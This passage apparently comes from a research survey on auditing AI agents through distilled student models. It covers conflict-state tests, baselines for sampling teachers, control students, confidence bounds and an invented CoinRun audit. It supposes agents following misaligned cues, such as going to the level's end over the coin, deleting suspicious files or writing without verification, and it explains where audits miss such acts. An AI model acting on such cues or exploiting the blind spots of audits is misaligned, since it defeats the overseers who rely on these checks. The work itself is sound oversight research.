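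Anyone making the claim about a language-model agent must also state which part of the agent it concerns. Luo, Wang and colleagues (manuscript dated 2027), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, divide an agent into a model, reusable resources such as stored skills, and a harness, the code that runs the agent and limits what it can do. They ask for separate evidence of what the student retains after training, what that retained part causes the student to do, and how well the student performs on new tasks.

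Suppose a coding agent undoes a change after a test fails. Its model may have learned to do so, a stored skill may recommend it, or the harness may enforce it. A record of the agent's actions fits all three explanations. Luo and colleagues recommend finding out which is true of a student by restoring one component at a time to its state before distillation and measuring the difference in performance. An auditor who can't access the teacher's components should make claims only about the teacher as a whole. Otherwise, the auditor might attribute caution to the teacher's model when it came from the harness.

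### Building the conflict states

An auditor can find candidate cues by reading a student, looking for correlations in the environment and listing everything the teacher observes. The auditor then needs states where these cues would lead to different actions. Changing one feature at a time makes the result easier to interpret, but even a single change can disturb a model because the altered input is unfamiliar.

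*Staged Semantic Distillation* (Niu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful check for this. The researchers cloned 200 language-model agents that trade in a simulated stock market. Each agent writes an analysis of the day, then decides whether to buy or sell. The student is a small network that represents the analysis as 1,024 numbers and writes no text. To test whether the student used the analysis, the researchers replaced it with one from another agent. This changed 64.7% of the student's decisions when the other agent was on the opposite side of the market, but only 12.8% when it was on the same side.

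The second figure estimates how much of the effect comes from swapping in any foreign analysis. An auditor of a CoinRun agent can do the same by moving the coin in two ways, one that conflicts with the direction of the level's end and one that does not. If student and teacher disagree equally often in both cases, the conflict is probably not the cause of their disagreement.

The tests should also include cases where a rule ought to stop the agent. Luo and colleagues give the example of a workflow that must verify something before writing to a file. Verification has to fail in at least one test, because when it succeeds, a student that would write regardless looks the same as one that obeys the rule.

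It also helps to test a student with input changes that should not affect its answers. Wang cites MetaCompress, which tests distilled code models by altering programs without changing what they do. Tests with it showed that students with good conventional accuracy could lose up to 285% more performance than their teachers under adversarial attack.

### Agreement depends on whose states the auditor uses

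Liu's September 2026 study shows how misleading it can be when descriptions of two agents agree. It treats auditability as several separate properties, including trace fidelity (the record contains what the agent did), rule overlap (the similarity between sets of rules extracted from two agents' records) and behavioural agreement (the share of new states in which the agents choose the same action).

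Liu measured all three on CartPole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Four numbers describe the state, and Liu divided each into four ranges, which gives 256 possible conditions. Liu extracted a rule for a condition if the agent had chosen the same action there at least eight times and at least 70% of the time. The first row of the table covers all eight agents, and the rest covers two of them.

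| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Trace fidelity | All 1,122,403 replayed steps matched the record |
| Rule overlap | The agents shared 58% of their combined rules, with no conflict in 77 shared conditions |
| Behavioural agreement | The agents chose the same action in 51.38% of 10,000 new states |

Always guessing the more common action in each agent's half of the sample would have been right 51.32% of the time, and the agents agreed hardly more often than that.

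Half of the new states came from the first agent's runs and half from the second's. In the first agent's states, that agent pushed left and right about equally often, while the second chose the same action all 5,000 times. In the second agent's states, the second pushed left and right about equally often, while the first chose one action 4,994 times out of 5,000. Each agent hardly responded to differences between the other's states.

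A student may match its teacher in the states the teacher visits but not in those it reaches itself. An auditor should therefore report the match rate for each set of states separately, because an average of 80% could mean 80% in both, or 99% in one and 61% in the other.

Liu trained these agents independently, so the result doesn't show that clones agree this poorly with their teachers. The conditions were also coarse, and two agents can share a rule for a condition but act differently in most of the states it covers. But an auditor can run into the same problem by comparing a readable student with a readable summary of the teacher instead of comparing the student's actions with the teacher's.

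The study also shows that how the teacher chose its recorded actions matters. During training, Liu's agents sampled actions according to their probabilities, but in the tests they always took the most probable action. On Acrobot, a policy that combined the rules of all eight agents scored −443 when the rules came from sampled actions and −142 when they came from the most probable ones. On CartPole the scores were 206 and 191, so the effect depends on the task. An auditor should preferably train the student on actions that the teacher chose in the same way as it chooses them in use.

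### Teachers that disagree with themselves

Many language-model agents sample their answers, so the same teacher may act differently when it meets the same situation twice. If p(a|x) is the probability of action a in state x, two independent draws agree with probability

Σ p(a|x)²

If a teacher sells 80% of the time and buys 20% of the time, even a perfect copy that also samples would match its recorded decisions only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time.

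Niu and colleagues measured this baseline by rerunning their teacher 20 times on each of 1,998 recorded decisions. In one version, the teacher kept its recorded analysis and only made the decision again. In the other, the teacher also wrote a new analysis each time, and the student had to write its own too. The first two rows of the table use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on recorded purchases and recorded sales.

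| | Recorded analysis | New analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's new decisions match the recorded ones | 93.7% | 78.6% |
| Student's decisions match the recorded ones | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| Student's figure divided by the teacher's | 97.1% | 92.3% |
| Student and teacher have the same most likely decision | 93.1% | 77.0% |

A score of 72.5% looks like a poor copy on its own, but much better relative to the 78.6% baseline. However, the ratio can overstate how good a copy the student is. A student that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is already 53.4% of the first baseline and 63.6% of the second.

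The ratio can also exceed 100%. In the earlier example, a student that always sells matches 80% of the teacher's decisions, while the teacher matches only 68% of its own. The student would score 118% without reproducing a single purchase. The last row of the table shows that, with new analyses, the student's most likely decision differed from the teacher's in 23% of cases, even though the ratio was 92.3%.

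An auditor who only wants the average baseline can query the teacher twice in each of many states and count the matching pairs. Estimating the probabilities in any one state requires repeating the query more times. The teacher should also stay the same throughout, which is hard to guarantee when a company runs the model on its own servers. Niu and colleagues repeated 128 of their cases four days later and found that the baseline had moved by less than half a percentage point.

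### The same top choice with different probabilities

Checking whether student and teacher favour the same action doesn't show how strongly each favours it. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a student language model, fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and on-policy distillation. They measured how often the student's most likely token matched the teacher's, and how far apart the two models' probabilities were.

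For the second measure they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

It is zero if the distributions are identical and, unlike the KL divergence, does not depend on which model comes first.

| Models | Training method | Same top choice | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language | Fine-tuning | 83.88% | 0.07208 |
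| | On-policy distillation | 83.67% | 0.06431 |
| Text only | Fine-tuning | 94.25% | 0.01720 |
| | On-policy distillation | 93.82% | 0.01468 |

In both settings, the student whose top choices agreed slightly more often with the teacher's also had probabilities that diverged more from the teacher's. An auditor who selected a student by top-choice agreement would have picked the one with the larger divergence.

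Suppose a teacher archives a suspicious file with probability 0.60 and deletes it with probability 0.40. One student archives it with probability 0.99, so it has the same top choice as the teacher, but the divergence is 0.143. Another archives it with probability 0.49, so its top choice is to delete the file, but the divergence is only 0.006. The first student would almost never delete the file, so an audit of it would miss the deletion that the teacher chooses 40% of the time.

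Dong and colleagues measured each student on text it had written itself, so some of the difference between students may come from their different contexts. An auditor should also compare students on a shared set of contexts. The researchers kept only the 20 most likely tokens at each point, which would leave out a rare misaligned act.

Students trained on an agent's work can also be more concentrated than their teacher. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares a coding agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a student trained on its recorded work. The student used every type of action that its teacher used, but the entropy of its actions was 0.41 bits lower, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 25% fewer actions. A list of the student's action types would therefore match the teacher's, even though the two use those actions at different frequencies.

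If the teacher always takes its most probable action, comparing its top choices with the student's is enough. If the teacher samples its actions, the auditor should compare the two models' action probabilities, either directly or as estimated from repeated runs. In either case, the auditor should report the rate of the specific act under investigation, because an average over all actions can hide it.

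### Other seeds and control students

Dang and colleagues' students acquired a deletion bias that varied from seed to seed, so testing one student is not enough. Even a trait that every student shows may not come from the teacher, so the auditor also needs a control.

In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) used two controls for image and sound classifiers and small language models. The first control had the same initial weights as the teacher but learned the task independently, from data in a different order. The second was distilled from a "teacher" that gave every class the same probability. For each experimental setting, they trained three teachers, and ten students or controls per teacher.

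The study counts information as passing from teacher to student only if the student resembles the teacher significantly more than both controls do. By this standard, transfer was often small or absent. The uninformative teacher often produced the most accurate students, so a student's improvement during distillation is not evidence that it copied its teacher.

The researchers also split agreement according to whether the teacher was right:

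gain when right = agreement of student − agreement of control, where the teacher is right

gain when wrong = agreement of student − agreement of control, where the teacher is wrong

When transfer was substantial, the student's gain over a control in agreement with the teacher tended to be larger on cases the teacher got wrong than on cases it got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues see this as a safety concern because distillation can spread a teacher's errors. It is encouraging for an auditor, because a student that copies errors can reveal them. Some of the difference may reflect how much room there was to improve. If a control already agrees with the teacher on 97% of the cases the teacher gets right, a student can gain at most 3 percentage points on those cases.

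The control should differ from the student only in its teacher. In their audit of risk scores, Tan and colleagues used the same type of model, the same people and the same features for both models they compared. For language models, Tang and Yen kept a question only if every version of the teacher, including a control version, had answered it correctly at least once, so their students learned from different teachers' answers to the same questions. This avoids a problem in Dang and colleagues' experiment, where the filter removed many more plans from the biased teachers than from the controls.

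Luo and colleagues also recommend testing the student before distillation. If a language model already deleted suspicious files before it was trained on the teacher's work, its deletions afterwards are weak evidence about the teacher.

### A worked audit with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. An auditor suspects that a CoinRun agent heads for the end of the level instead of the coin. For simplicity, the agent can only move left or right. The auditor has cloned the agent into a smaller network and can also query the original in new states.

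The auditor builds 200 conflict states, each from a different level, with the coin and the level's end in opposite directions. In another 200 states, the coin has also moved but still lies in the same direction as the level's end. A control student learned from a different agent known to follow the coin.

| States | Teacher agrees with itself | Student agrees with teacher | Control agrees with teacher |
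|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded from the teacher | 99.6% | 99% | 98.8% |
| Visited by the student | 99.4% | 97% | 96% |
| Coin moved, no conflict | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| Coin moved, conflict | 98% | 62% | 20% |

The student agrees with the teacher almost perfectly until the cues conflict, when agreement falls to 62%. Unfamiliar coin positions cannot explain the drop, because agreement stays at 97% when the coin moves without creating a conflict. The teacher's inconsistency explains at most a small part of it. Chance cannot explain it either, because with 200 independent tests the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 69%.

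The next table shows which cue each policy followed in the 200 conflict states.

| | Student goes to the end | Student goes to the coin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher goes to the end | 110 | 70 | 180 |
| Teacher goes to the coin | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

The teacher has the suspected fault, since it followed the end of the level in 90% of the conflict states. The student did so in only 58%, so an audit of the student alone would have found the fault but understated it. The control agreed with the teacher far less often, which suggests that the student learned part of its habit from this teacher's actions. The auditor should train more students before relying on that conclusion.

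An auditor can reasonably use the student in the teacher's place to study individual moves in ordinary levels, but not to measure how strongly the misaligned cue influences the teacher. Interpreting the student's internals would also be risky, because any explanation of why it went for the coin would describe behaviour the teacher did not show in 70 of 84 cases.

A report that gave only the 62% would leave out the most important result. An auditor who knew just that figure and the student's rate of 58% could conclude only that the teacher's rate was between 20% and 96%. It would be 20% if the student went to the end and the teacher to the coin in every state where they disagreed, and 96% if they always did the reverse.

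### When no test finds a disagreement

Suppose another student agrees with its teacher in all of 300 independent conflict tests. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The disagreement rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a disagreement. An agent that makes thousands of decisions a day could still reach many states where the student is wrong about it.

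The calculation requires independent tests. If the 300 states are ten consecutive frames from each of 30 levels, and the result is always the same within a level, the auditor has only 30 independent tests and the limit is about 9.5%.

Testing several cues also weakens the conclusion. With ten cues and 300 tests of each, an auditor who wants 95% confidence in all ten limits at once has to use a stricter threshold for each, which raises each limit from 1% to about 1.8%. The limits apply only to the cues tested, and only in states like the ones tested.

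### If the teacher is available, why use a student?

An auditor who can query the teacher freely has little reason to use a student as evidence, because measuring intervention agreement requires the teacher's actions in the altered states, and those actions already show whether the teacher follows the cue. In the invented audit, the student added nothing to the finding that the teacher went to the end of the level in 180 of 200 states.

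A student can still help the auditor decide where to look, because trying every combination of features is impractical even with unlimited queries. The auditor can read a simple student for ideas, or search a fast one for failures, before testing the teacher.

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for agents that park a car, keep a simulated humanoid upright and drive along a road. The researchers train a model on the log of the agent's training. One part clones the agent's actions, and other parts predict what happens next and whether the episode ends in failure. Given a new starting situation, such as a different parking layout, the model simulates several episodes and estimates the risk of failure. The researchers then run the real agent in the situations with the highest estimated risk.

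In the three tasks, the method found an average of 29%, 22% and 79% more new failures than the best competing method for the same number of real runs. The competitors also used learned models to choose the tests, so these figures do not show how much better the method is than testing the agent directly. The failures were crashes, falls and similar problems, and nobody checked whether a misaligned cue had caused them.

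Xu and colleagues also found that the training log no longer matched the final parking agent's behaviour. When they reran that agent in 4,547 recorded situations, 71 of the recorded failures, more than half, became successes, and 20 recorded successes became failures. A student trained on such a log may reproduce habits that its teacher has since lost, which is another reason to confirm findings on the current teacher.

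If the auditor confirms findings on the teacher, a cue that the student has added leads only to a wasted test. A cue that the student has lost is more dangerous, because searching the student may never turn up the states that would reveal it. The auditor should therefore reserve some tests for states chosen independently of the student.

A student can also be worth using because it takes less time and compute to run. Niu and colleagues ran theirs through 20 simulations of ten trading days in 12 minutes. They estimate that the original agents would have needed about three hours and 400,000 calls to a language model. The faster runs make it easier to find unusual market conditions, but measuring how often the original agents would misbehave in those conditions still requires testing them directly.

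### When queries are scarce

An auditor with a limited number of queries has to divide them between finding faults and measuring agreement. States in which several students disagree are good places to look for faults, but they cannot be used to estimate the overall rate of agreement because the auditor chose them for being difficult. For that estimate, the auditor has to draw states at random from all conflict states.

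An auditor with 100 queries might spend 60 on random conflict states, 15 on repeating some of those to see how consistent the teacher is, and 25 on states where the students disagree or appear to misbehave. If the student matches the teacher in all 60 random states, the two could still disagree in almost 5% of conflict states.

Confirming a fault takes only a few well-chosen queries, but 60 matching answers still leave considerable room for a fault in the teacher that the student did not copy. A small number of queries is therefore more useful for checking a student's suspicious behaviour than for certifying a student that looks harmless.

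### When there are only recordings

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) try to explain an agent's behaviour from observed states and actions alone. They fit a decision tree to the behaviour, find the branch that applies in a given state and ask a language model to put it into words. In one of their tasks, an engineer robot searches a building and clears rubble. If the branch for an eastward move tests only whether rooms are unexplored, the explanation is that the robot is exploring and ignoring the rubble.

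The researchers acknowledge that a decision tree does not model causes. They fit the tree with DAgger, which normally queries the teacher, so an auditor with only a fixed set of recordings could not follow the procedure exactly.

They tested the explanations on agents with hand-written rules, whose real intentions they knew. When robots that prioritised exploration were pursuing a long-term goal, a human expert judged that the explanations named the right strategy in 90% of 20 cases but the right goal in only 25%. In the same type of situation, the system predicted the robot's next action correctly 95% of the time. The language model may have caused some of the errors, but the gap is a reason not to infer a teacher's goal from a student that predicts its actions well.

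Without access to the teacher, the auditor can look for conflict states that occurred naturally. Some must go into training, or the student will have little chance to learn what the teacher does when the cues conflict, and the rest must be held out for testing. The auditor can train on one half and test on the other, then swap the halves and repeat. The split should be by episode, because neighbouring frames are too similar to be independent.

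Luo and colleagues point out that the log may also contain no information about states that only the student reaches. Agreement on recordings therefore supports claims only about the recorded conditions, and an auditor cannot extend those claims to a new conflict state by running the student there.

The auditor can first rehearse the audit on other teachers. The auditor trains several agents in a similar environment, some to follow the coin and some to follow the end of the level, then records them in ordinary levels and clones them in the same way as the real teacher. Wu and colleagues could trace cues in classifiers because they had planted them, and in a rehearsal the auditor likewise knows which cue each teacher was trained to follow. If students of both groups follow the end of the level equally often, finding that cue in the real teacher's student is no evidence about the teacher. If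 the groups differ clearly, the finding is some evidence, provided that the rehearsal agents resemble the real one in how they learned and what they can observe.
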